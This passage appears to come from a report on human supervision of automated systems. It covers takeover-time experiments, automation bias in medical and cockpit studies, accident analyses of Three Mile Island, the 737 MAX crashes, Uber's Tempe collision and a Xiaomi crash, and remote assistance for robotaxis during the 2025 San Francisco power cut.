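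Their measure of danger is time to collision, the gap to the car ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. Of the 2,031 events in which the gap was closing at disengagement, 78.5% reached a lower time to collision in the five seconds after it than in the five before. The choice of events explains some of that, since a gap that is already closing tends to keep closing for a while. Across all 3,827 events with measurements before and after disengagement, the share was 62.5%.

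A short derivation shows why braking does not help at once. If $s$ is the gap, $c$ the closing speed and $b$ the rate at which braking reduces the closing speed, then time to collision (TTC) changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\,\text{TTC}}{dt} = -1 + \frac{s\,b}{c^2}$$

If the gap is 30 metres and closing at 10 metres per second, the time to collision is 3 seconds. Braking makes the time to collision rise immediately only if the deceleration $b$ exceeds $10^2/30$, or about 3.3 metres per second squared. A driver who brakes steadily at 2 metres per second squared avoids the crash with 5 metres to spare, but the time to collision first drops to about 2.2 seconds. A falling time to collision therefore doesn't prove that a takeover is failing.

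A takeover criterion should therefore cover the time until the process is back within safe limits, for a stated proportion of operators. The first touch of the wheel is too early to stop measuring. Automatic protection should also stay active between that first touch and recovery, and Wang and Zhou argue for continuing to assess the need for braking support after disengagement. The times measured in driving do not carry over to a reactor or a ship, where processes may move much more slowly, but operators there also have to wait for the system to respond to their first action.

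### Performance after the automation fails

Drivers in takeover experiments usually get an alarm and a visible hazard, but when automation fails in a control room, the operator may have to work out what has happened. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules, and then made the program fail. People who had lost situation awareness while the program did the work took longer to make decisions without it, a difficulty engineers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss of awareness mainly to people passively receiving information instead of actively processing it, and found that people kept more awareness when they kept more control.

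Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) looked for the same pattern across 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. They ranked systems by degree of automation, which rises as the machine takes on later stages in the scheme of Parasuraman and colleagues, or does more within each stage. Higher degrees improved routine performance and reduced workload, but when the automation failed, people using more highly automated systems did worse. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The drop in performance seemed most likely when the machine selected actions as well as analysing information, which is close to the border between the NRC's insight and collaboration steps.

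Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, doubted that these findings held for professionals at work, as they would have to for designers to use them as a simple rule. They tested the predictions with expert operators doing realistic control tasks in a full-scope nuclear simulator, which reproduces a whole control room, and did not find the trade-off.

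Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that features of the simulation, measures and results limited the support for that conclusion. Three of the four people who wrote the reply had also worked on the original meta-analysis, so they had a position to defend. But their objection is fair in principle, because finding no difference shows that an effect is absent only if the experiment could have detected one.

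The two conflicting kinds of evidence have opposite weaknesses. Laboratory tasks can produce many failures and clean comparisons, but the participants have only just learned the job. Professional crews know the plant, share the work and have procedures to fall back on, all of which could reduce the effects of a failure, but there are few of them and each scenario takes a long time to run. It is quite possible that the lumberjack effect is real and that good crews can compensate for it in some scenarios.

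Findings on driving are still mixed, according to *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025). Some studies found that partial automation left drivers with a poor level of workload, while others found workload similar to manual driving. An earlier review, *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), concluded that drivers who turn to other tasks while using automation have worse situation awareness than in manual driving. The length of the automated period may also matter. Gruden and colleagues cite one study that found no difference in takeover performance between 5 and 20 minutes of automated driving, and another in which longer periods led to worse performance.

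The evidence does not allow a designer to assume that the operator will cope when the automation fails, or that they won't. The reasonable requirement is to test the crew with the automation failed, at the degree of automation the plant will use, before the safety analysis credits the crew's action. Assuming a lumberjack effect that doesn't exist leads to some unnecessary training, which is less serious than overlooking a real one and relying on a backup operator who can't do the job.

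### Wrong advice and silence

An AI system can fail while still running. Suppose one monitors a reactor's coolant and fails to detect a slowly drifting sensor. The operator sees no alert and does not check, which is an error of omission. If the system instead recommends opening the wrong valve, and the operator opens it even though another gauge contradicts the advice, that is an error of commission. Both are forms of automation bias.

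*AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), a review for nuclear safety analysts, brings together experiments on both kinds of error. In cockpit simulations, pilots followed incorrect automated recommendations that contradicted other available evidence. Some had earlier said they would not shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert, but did so when one appeared in the simulator. Interviews and questionnaires about what operators would do are therefore weak evidence for crediting a human action.

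Most of the controlled research on advice comes from medicine, where experimenters can give clinicians good or bad recommendations and compare their diagnoses with a known answer. Stein reports a randomised trial on chest pain in which help from the language model GPT-4 raised accuracy from 47% to 65% for one patient group and from 63% to 80% for another. But when researchers deliberately corrupted a system for reading electrocardiograms, the accuracy of trainee doctors fell from 57% to 48%. In other studies, clinicians switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases after receiving automated guidance.

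The most useful comparison comes from a large randomised study of written patient cases across 13 US states. Accurate AI raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. Stein calls the harm more than three times the benefit, which is true for the 2.9-point gain, but the ratio is about 2.6 for the 4.4-point gain.

A rough calculation shows how both supporters and critics of AI advice can cite these numbers. If the AI misleads in a fraction $q$ of cases and adds $b$ points in the rest, the average effect is zero when

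$$q = \frac{b}{b + 11.3}$$

With $b$ at 2.9 the break-even point is about 20%, and with $b$ at 4.4 it is about 28%. An adviser that misleads less often than that improves accuracy on average. This calculation assumes that the study's two conditions can represent a single system performing well and performing badly, and it treats every mistake as equally serious. A reactor operator may get useful advice on hundreds of routine adjustments and still be worse off if the one bad recommendation comes during a loss of coolant.

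These figures suggest that people's errors are not independent of the machine's, but none is exactly the probability that the dependence calculation needed. The 6% to 11%, for example, leaves out clinicians who were already wrong before the advice came. A control room also differs from a hospital, because its crews can compare readings and have alarms from separate equipment. Stein writes about the review of safety documents, which may take months, and he acknowledges that direct evidence on AI in nuclear regulatory work is still limited.

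Adding people to check the machine may help less than expected. In the experiments Stein cites, teams were no better than individuals at responding to irregularities that the automation had failed to flag. Experts made fewer bias errors than novices but still made them. People who had internalised personal accountability for their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds, but merely complying with procedures had no similar effect. This makes operator rules harder to draft, because a provision can name a responsible person, but whether that person feels responsible also depends on the job and the employer.

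Where time allows, the operator should form a view before seeing the machine's answer and have evidence that did not pass through the machine. A maintenance planner can easily write down a provisional diagnosis first, but an operator with 90 seconds to decide can't, so the separate sensor and alarm matter more for urgent decisions.

### Do explanations help?

In the randomised study of patient cases, explanations did little to help clinicians working with biased AI, even though a competent person might be expected to spot bad reasons once the machine gives them. Compared with working unaided, the clinicians' accuracy was 11.3 points lower with biased AI alone and 9.1 points lower when the AI also gave an explanation. The difference between the two was not statistically significant. Stein says that current forms of explanation do not reliably protect people against automation bias, but does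 not reject explanation altogether.

This evidence concerns explanations that give grounds for a conclusion. An operator who supervises a process often needs other information. If an AI inserts a control rod, even an accurate list of the inputs that most influenced the network may be of little use. The operator wants to know what the AI commanded, whether the rod moved, what power level should follow and whether the reactor reached it. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning have also worked on this kind of transparency for nuclear control rooms, by which they mean that the interface makes the automation's goals, activities and effects directly observable.

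Wang and Zhou found an example of what such a display might reveal when they reviewed recordings of 323 takeovers in which the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle ahead. In about 30%, that vehicle was plainly visible in the video but missing, late or inconsistent in the recorded signals. The recordings do not show which component was at fault. A driver who saw on the dashboard that the car had not registered the vehicle ahead would have a reason to brake early, even without knowing how the algorithm works. This is only a plausible inference, since the study did not test such a display. Looking at the display would also take the driver's eyes off the road.

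Experiments on informative warnings have had mixed results. Zhang and colleagues found that alerts showing a hazard's location had almost no effect on takeover time, though they note that these alerts could still improve what the driver does next. Gruden and colleagues cite one study in which a recommended steering direction shortened reactions and reduced mental workload. They also report that meaningful vibration patterns generally did not improve takeovers and could increase mental load. A wrong steering recommendation can lead the driver to commit an error of commission by following it.

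Situation awareness may help more at some stages of a takeover than at others. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), it was the main influence on how quickly drivers looked back at the road and pressed the mode switch. For the first conscious control action, it explained little beyond the effect of spare capacity, the mental resources drivers had left for the task. A display that adds information but uses up this capacity could therefore prompt drivers to look at the road sooner but delay their first control action.

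The interface should therefore show what the automation has commanded, how the plant has responded and how that compares with the expected response. The plant readings again need to come from a separate source. The designer has to test the display with both right and wrong advice, because an explanation that raises trust in both does not help operators detect errors.

### Practice, rare faults and small samples

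In most of these experiments, participants knew or soon learned that something would go wrong. Of the 129 studies in the collection by Zhang and colleagues, 92 tested the same people under more than one condition, and drivers responded about a second faster the second time. The participants in the motorway study by Merat and colleagues had already used the simulator's automation in two earlier experiments. A plant operator may go years without seeing a serious fault in the automation, and would probably respond to an unexpected one more slowly than these participants did. Average response times also leave out people who never responded.

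Simulators may also bias results the other way, because drivers who feel little danger may respond more slowly than they would on the road. Liang and colleagues compare the 2.72-second mean with an average of 1.14 seconds, calculated from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, and warn against applying simulator times to real cars. Only 5 of the 129 studies used a real car. Participants also differ between simulators. Students are common in the simpler university simulators, while company simulators tend to attract middle-aged drivers, so some of the difference in results between simulators may be due to the drivers.

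Sample size is a harder limit, because safety depends on rare failures. Suppose 26 drivers all take over successfully. The highest failure probability $p$ that is still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

$$(1-p)^{26} = 0.05$$

which gives a $p$ of about 11%. A perfect score from 26 people cannot rule out that one operator in ten would fail. To support a failure rate below one in 1,000, an experimenter would need about 3,000 successes in a row from different people, all under conditions that resemble the real fault. No control-room simulator is likely to see that many licensed operators. Experiments can therefore expose an unworkable design and compare two displays, but they can't by themselves justify the very low human error rates that some safety analyses would like to use.

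Practice is one of the few remedies with experimental support. Stein reports that aviation training reduces automation bias most when the instructor makes the automation fail, rather than only warning that it might, though some bias remains. Such exercises would also show an employer which operators have begun to accept everything the automation suggests. Loss of skill is harder to study in experiments, because it may take months or years and a session lasts an hour or two. Like Bainbridge, Stein recommends periodic exercises without the machine. The experiments are little help in deciding how often to hold them, because the one-second gain at a second takeover was measured within the same experiment, which doesn't show how much of the gain would remain after a year of uneventful monitoring.

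## Accidents in which the operator was the last safeguard

Experiments can time people's responses to a staged failure, but they leave out many of the conditions of a real one, such as a cluttered control room, a company's staffing decisions or months of routine. Accident investigators can reconstruct some of these conditions. In the four cases below, automatic equipment failed or reached its limits, leaving an operator as the last safeguard.

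Official investigators examined three of the four cases: the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and a fatal collision between an Uber test car and a pedestrian. For the fourth, the crash of a Xiaomi SU7 in China, the times and speeds come from the manufacturer. The reactor and the aircraft had conventional automation. Uber's car relied partly on machine learning, and the Xiaomi probably did too.

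### Three Mile Island, 1979

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Automatic equipment shut down the turbine and the reactor, started the emergency feedwater pumps and opened a relief valve to lower the pressure. The operators had to confirm that these actions had worked and correct any that had not.

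Closed valves blocked both emergency feedwater lines, so the pumps could not deliver water. The relief valve should have shut once the pressure fell, but it had stuck open and was letting coolant escape from the reactor.

Neither fault was easy to see from the control room. Fourteen seconds into the accident, an operator noticed that the emergency pumps were running, but he missed the two lights that indicated the closed valves. A yellow maintenance tag covered one of the lights. The light for the relief valve showed only whether the control system had ordered the valve to shut, so when the light went out, the operators believed the valve had closed. A shift supervisor told the President's Commission investigating the accident that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit, which would make a new alarm hard to spot.

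The operators had far more time than a driver would. They found the closed feedwater valves after eight minutes, a delay that mattered little. The relief valve leaked for more than two hours before someone shut a backup valve on the same line. Meanwhile, the water level read high in the pressuriser, the tank that regulates the reactor's pressure, and the operators had been trained not to let it fill completely. They therefore cut back the emergency cooling while the reactor was losing coolant, and part of the core melted. Understanding the problem took almost all of those two hours.

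The President's Commission found that the operators' actions had turned a minor fault into a serious accident. It attributed those actions to poor training, unclear procedures, control room design and a failure to learn from earlier incidents. It also criticised the plant's managers for tolerating instruments out of calibration and tags hanging over the panels.

The reforms covered both people and equipment. According to *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, by the US nuclear industry's trade body, NEI, the commission called for accredited training institutions for operators and their immediate supervisors, and for the industry to set its own standards of excellence. The NRC then required a direct indication of whether relief valves are open or closed, which corrects the fault that misled the operators. It also required a console that displays the most important safety readings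 and control-room designs that follow human factors principles. These two changes address the wider problem of too much poorly organized information.

### Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed shortly after take-off, one flown by Lion Air in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other by Ethiopian Airlines in March 2019. All 346 people on board died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, took part in both investigations. Its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) uses the preliminary accident reports to examine how Boeing had assessed the system involved.

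That system, called MCAS, could push the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. It did so in manual flight with the flaps retracted if either of two sensors indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. On both flights the left sensor was faulty. It read about 20 degrees higher than the right one on the Lion Air aircraft and about 59 degrees higher on the Ethiopian one.

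Boeing expected pilots to recognise an unwanted push by the turning trim wheel, the heavier controls or the change in flight path, and to correct it immediately. If the pushes continued, the pilots were to follow the runaway stabiliser procedure, which includes cutting off the electric trim with two switches and trimming the aircraft by hand.

The faulty sensor also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. None of these warnings indicated a problem with the stabiliser. Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the stabiliser's movement without the sensor fault or the other alerts, so the problem was easier for the test pilots to diagnose.

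The first automatic pushes lasted nine or ten seconds. Pilots could stop or reverse a push with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS pushed again five seconds later if the sensor still read high. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew fully countered all but the last few pushes. They had to respond to a new push every few seconds and work out the cause in between.

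The Ethiopian crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. But the aircraft was still out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim movements, which suggests the switches were no longer in the cutout position. Another automatic push followed five seconds later.

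Boeing had rated unwanted MCAS activation as a "major" hazard, two grades below "catastrophic". The rating, which determined how strict the system's safety requirements would be, assumed that the pilots would respond in time. In effect, this assumption lowered the standard the equipment had to meet. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for the effect of several simultaneous alerts. AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) quotes the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, as saying that "the crews did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they ...".

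On 7 November 2018, between the two crashes, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered new flight manual text describing the effects of a false sensor reading and instructing pilots to leave the switches in cutout for the rest of the flight. The second crash, four months later, suggests that better instructions were not enough. The FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020 with software that compares both sensors and pushes the nose down only once per event.

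The NTSB also made seven recommendations to the FAA. It said that manufacturers of all large airliners, not only this one, should consider every alert that can accompany a fault before they assume that pilots will respond correctly, and that the FAA should develop validated methods for testing such assumptions. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had found that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. Neogi and colleagues described a similar gap in 2025.

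### Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018

Uber's test car drove itself along routes the company had mapped. On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, it was travelling at about 44 mph when a woman pushing a bicycle crossed the road away from any crosswalk. The car struck and killed her.

One employee sat in the driver's seat. Uber's procedures required her to watch the road and the system, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot above the brake, take over in an emergency, and log unusual events on a tablet. Until autumn 2017, a second employee had done the logging. Uber dropped that position after the tablet made logging simpler, and could then put more cars on the road.

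The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) combines the car's data with video of the operator.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification alternates between "vehicle" and "other" |
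| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | The classification returns to "other", and the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | The software identifies a bicycle in the car's path and recognises an emergency, but withholds braking |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The first audible alert sounds |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Without those positions, it could not work out where she was going, and Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians to cross outside crosswalks. The NTSB notes that developers of such systems rely on machine learning and should expect classification errors. But Uber's own design rules made the software discard the position history and delay braking.

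Uber's engineers had introduced the one-second delay because they feared that false alarms would cause violent braking, and they relied on the operator to act in the meantime. The car gave no alert when the delay began. When it ended, the software could brake at up to 0.71 g, where 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity, but only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually.

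The recorded speeds allow a rough check on what this rule cost. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was moving at 19.3 metres per second and had about 22.3 metres left. To stop in that distance it needed a deceleration of

$$\frac{v^2}{2d} = \frac{19.3^2}{2 \times 22.3} \approx 8.4 \text{ m/s}^2$$

or about 0.85 g. This was more than the software allowed but less than the 0.92 g that police calculated for that car on that road. On paper, immediate full braking would have stopped the car just in time. Real brakes need a moment to build up force, so the car might still have hit her, but much more slowly than 39 mph.

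The car, a Volvo, also had factory-fitted emergency braking. Uber had arranged for it to switch off whenever the test system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. Even if the driver did not respond, the simulated car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation came from the manufacturer and assumed ideal sensors, though a British track test had similar results.

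The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. Her phone streamed a television programme throughout the trip, and she spent about a third of the driving time looking down. The contributing factors the NTSB listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against their complacency, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

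Uber restarted testing in December 2018 with two people in each car, real-time monitoring of their attention and a top speed of 25 mph. It kept Volvo's emergency braking on and later removed the one-second delay. These changes applied only to Uber. The NTSB, which cannot impose rules, recommended that the federal road safety agency require developers to submit safety assessments, which were then voluntary, and that it evaluate their plans for keeping operators attentive. It also recommended that Arizona require an application and expert review before any test.

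### Xiaomi SU7 in Anhui, 2025

The Xiaomi crash killed three university students in the Chinese province of Anhui on the night of 29 March 2025. Shen reported for the news site Jiemian that the authorities in the city of Tongling had set up a special investigation team. The details below are Xiaomi's account, not official findings. Xiaomi compiled its timeline from vehicle data it had submitted to the police, according to CarNewsChina's *First fatal accident involving Xiaomi SU7 claims three lives on Chinese highway* (2025).

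The car was in a driver-assistance mode called Navigate on Autopilot, which manages speed and lane changes on motorways while the driver remains responsible for supervising it. The car was travelling at 116 km/h towards a section where roadworks had diverted traffic. Gizmochina's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 crash kills three* (2025) notes that this basic version relied on cameras and lacked lidar, a laser-based distance sensor fitted to the more expensive models. Recognising objects in camera images usually takes machine learning, so the SU7 probably used it.

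Fortune (2025), citing the company's statement, reported that the car had issued alerts because the driver was apparently not holding the wheel. A warning about an obstacle then came seconds before the crash. According to the logs reported by Carscoops, the driver turned the wheel about 22 degrees to the left with 31% braking, then, a second later, slightly to the right with 38% braking. The car hit a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h.

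Press accounts differ on how soon the driver took over after the warning. KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* reports that the driver took over within a second and crashed three seconds later. TechNode's *Five key facts about a dramatic Xiaomi EV crash that kills three* (2025) puts the gap between the warning and manual control at up to three seconds.

A second or two could decide whether the driver had time to stop. At a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, a car needs about 65 metres to stop from 116 km/h. If the SU7 took three seconds to slow to 97 km/h between takeover and impact, it covered about 89 metres, enough to stop under full braking. If it took two seconds, it covered only 59 metres and would have hit the barrier at about 35 km/h even under full braking. Both results assume full braking from the moment of takeover. In the experiments, people often needed several more seconds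 to regain control after their first reaction.

Chinese regulators tightened their supervision of driver assistance after the crash. In April 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told carmakers to test these systems thoroughly, state their limits clearly and stop exaggerating their abilities in advertisements. In September 2025 it published a draft mandatory standard for public comment, planned to take effect in 2027. The draft would require cars to check that drivers keep their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road. A hands-on check might not have prevented this crash because, according to Xiaomi, the car had already issued a hands-on alert. The driver would have had more time if the car had detected the roadworks earlier or approached them more slowly.

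### Does human error explain the accidents?

In each case someone at the controls could have acted differently, so human error played a part. Whether that error explains the accident depends on what the person could have known and done at the time.

| Accident | What the operator could have known | What the operator could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | The valve light was misleading, but high temperatures in the pipe beyond the valve suggested a leak | Shut the backup valve, or keep the emergency cooling on |
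| Lion Air | The nose kept dropping, amid alerts that suggested other faults | Use the cutout switches |
| Ethiopian Airlines | The same, plus the new text in the flight manual | Leave the switches in cutout and trim by hand |
| Tempe | A pedestrian was in plain view on a lit road | Brake |
| Xiaomi (company account) | An obstacle lay ahead, seconds before impact | Brake harder, perhaps too late |

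Human error explains most at Tempe. The operator had completed three weeks of training and driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and she broke a rule she knew. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. That is a narrow margin, since drivers in simulators took 2.72 seconds on average, even though an alarm prompted most of them.

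But firing this operator would not have made the next one pay attention. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber's occasional checks of in-car video caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. The company retrained nine and dismissed nine. During the same period, however, it removed the second person from its cars, and it was still testing with one operator when the crash happened. This operator had come to the company's attention only for a performance award.

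The explanation is weaker for the other official cases. The operators at Three Mile Island could plausibly attribute the high temperatures to a valve that had been leaking before the accident. Three 737 MAX crews faced the same kind of fault, including a Lion Air crew that flew one of the aircraft just before its final flight. According to the NTSB, the three crews responded differently from one another, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. When several trained crews do not respond as assumed in a safety analysis, it is more useful to look for the error in the analysis than in any one pilot.

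The operators in these cases also faced different problems. The reactor and aircraft crews knew early on that something was wrong but could not tell what. The operator at Tempe had nothing to diagnose and only needed to watch the road. A supervisor of an AI-controlled reactor might face both problems, with long quiet periods followed by a fault that is hard to interpret. Measures against inattention, such as a camera that tracks the operator's gaze, would help only with the quiet periods.

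### The interventions that nobody investigates

An accident investigation can prove that a failure mechanism is real, as the Tempe investigation did for software that withholds braking while it waits for a distracted human. Investigations can't show how often operators fail, because successful interventions seldom lead to a report. Ten accidents might come from 1,000 emergencies in which operators failed 1% of the time, or from 20 in which they failed half the time. The accident files would look the same, but the lower failure rate would be a good argument for keeping the operator, and the higher rate would be a good argument for a different safeguard.

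The earlier Lion Air flight is an exception, and investigators examined it only because the aircraft crashed on its next flight. The crew countered several automatic pushes before they noticed the pattern. The captain moved the switches to cutout, then back to normal, saw the problem return and moved them to cutout again for the rest of the flight. The pilots used manual trim and landed safely. According to the NTSB, the captain then told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light. The NTSB's account does not mention that he reported using the cutout switches, which had saved the flight.

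Something similar had happened before Three Mile Island. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power, they found the leak in about 20 minutes, and the plant was not seriously damaged. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors urged it to send operators clearer instructions, but none had reached Three Mile Island by the time of the accident in March 1979. A rule requiring operators to report successful interventions, including what they did and what had misled them, might have helped the next crew in both cases.

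## Operating records where one person watches many machines

Companies that run driverless vehicles keep logs of ordinary days, which accident investigators lack. Waymo, for example, says it logs every interaction between a car and a remote worker. In principle, such logs could show how often operators succeed and how often they fail. They also cover a new arrangement, in which a few dozen people at Waymo help thousands of cars. At Three Mile Island, in the 737 MAX and in Uber's test car, one person or crew looked after one machine.

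Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is the leading operator of paid robotaxi rides in the United States. Much of what outsiders know about its remote staff dates from early 2026, when Senator Edward Markey questioned seven companies and a California regulator asked about a power outage in San Francisco.

### How a driverless car gets help

Nearly all of these workers are remote assistants, not remote drivers. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that its staff offer information and advice, as a dispatcher does for a human trucker. Tesla is the only one of the seven companies whose staff may drive a car remotely, as a last resort. They may take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and may drive it no faster than 10 mph.

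When a Waymo car's software meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a question, sometimes even though it could proceed without an answer. A dispatch system passes the question to an available agent with the right certification, who answers it or suggests a path. The software then uses or rejects the advice, and the agent returns to a pool to wait for a request from another car. Some questions are as simple as whether the cabin is clean. Waymo says that the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers.

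The agents do not watch the cars between requests, so they avoid the long, uneventful monitoring that Bainbridge thought people could not do. But they start each request with no situation awareness and have to understand a street scene in seconds.

Some requests take much longer. When a Waymo car struck a student pedestrian in Santa Monica, California, an agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The student reported minor injuries.

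### What the companies disclosed

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. The actual ratio at a given hour depends on how many cars are driving, and Waymo keeps it confidential. Roughly half of its agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. Only US staff handle collisions and deal with the police.

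The table combines the companies' letters with their later answers in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office. Latency here means the time a signal takes to travel one way between car and assistant.

| Company | One-way latency | Location of remote staff | Typical shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | Texas, Pennsylvania | 12 hours |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms, 500 ms at worst | Michigan | 7 hours 45 minutes |
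| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back | Nevada | Not given |
| Nuro | 200 ms | United States | Not given |
| Tesla | Not given | Texas, California | 7.5 hours of active work |
| Waymo | Median 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 9 hours |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst | United States | Not given |

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a latency limit for remote assistance. An assistant who tells a stationary car which lane to use can tolerate more delay than someone steering a moving one. The companies say that their software checks advice against current conditions before acting on it.

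Response time matters more for assistance, because it includes the wait for a free agent and the time the agent needs to think. Waymo puts the average at "a matter of seconds", but that average could include some very long waits. If 99% of answers took 5 seconds and 1% took half an hour, the average would be 23 seconds.

The companies also differ in how they prepare for more requests than their staff can handle. Zoox monitors how busy its assistants are and will call in more, move work to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available. Aurora requires that a truck stay safe if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the motorway. Stopping is a reasonable fallback for one truck beside a wide shoulder, but a city street offers less room to pull over.

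### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases it first sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that the car may cross, and the car waits for the answer.

The times below come from Waymo's (2026) filing with the California Public Utilities Commission and from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

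| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic lights fail, and Waymo's cars cope without notable problems |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual volume, and answers slow down |
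| 5:14 pm | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, which a stopped Waymo car delays by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service and tells cars to park or return |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives its largest number of reports about driverless cars |

SFMTA counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, stalled Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles, once for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent over two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted the company directly.

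In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published days after the event, Waymo wrote that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. It acknowledged that a spike in requests had created a backlog, and that the resulting delays added to the congestion "in some cases". The later filing adds that some cars waiting for confirmation stayed where they were at dark junctions. Waymo had little reason to invent this, since it reflects badly on its planning.

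The backlog doesn't explain every blockage, because the car at the substation was in the way more than two hours before requests surged. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that mobile networks had failed too, which could also have cut cars off from their assistants. In its filing, Waymo attributes the slow answers to the volume of requests and does not mention a loss of connection. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software.

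Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, an average of about two per car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) mistakenly reported these stops as more than 1,500 confused robotaxis. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Staff had to retrieve the other cars, 63 according to the county transportation authority (SFCTA).

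The overload also spread to other staff. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said that the surge in requests from cars had delayed answers on the first responder hotline. First responders who could have told Waymo which car to move first were therefore waiting on the phone.

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars. It has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send requests less often. These changes should help in the next power cut, but an earthquake might lead to different kinds of requests. SFMTA wants regulators to make companies write emergency plans and test them in exercises with the city.

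### How many machines can one person handle?

Robotics researchers use a simple formula, called fan-out, to estimate how many machines one operator can look after:

$$\text{machines per operator} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}} + 1$$

Neglect time is how long a machine can work without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator spends on it when it needs help. The 1 stands for the machine the operator is helping.

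Suppose that each car in a fleet of 1,000 needs help once an hour for 45 seconds. It drives for the other 3,555 seconds, so one operator can handle

$$\frac{3555}{45} + 1 = 80 \text{ cars}$$

and the fleet keeps 12.5 operators continuously busy. Because requests arrive unevenly, the company needs some spare capacity. If it employs 15 operators, and requests arrive at random and vary randomly in length, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of about 7 seconds.

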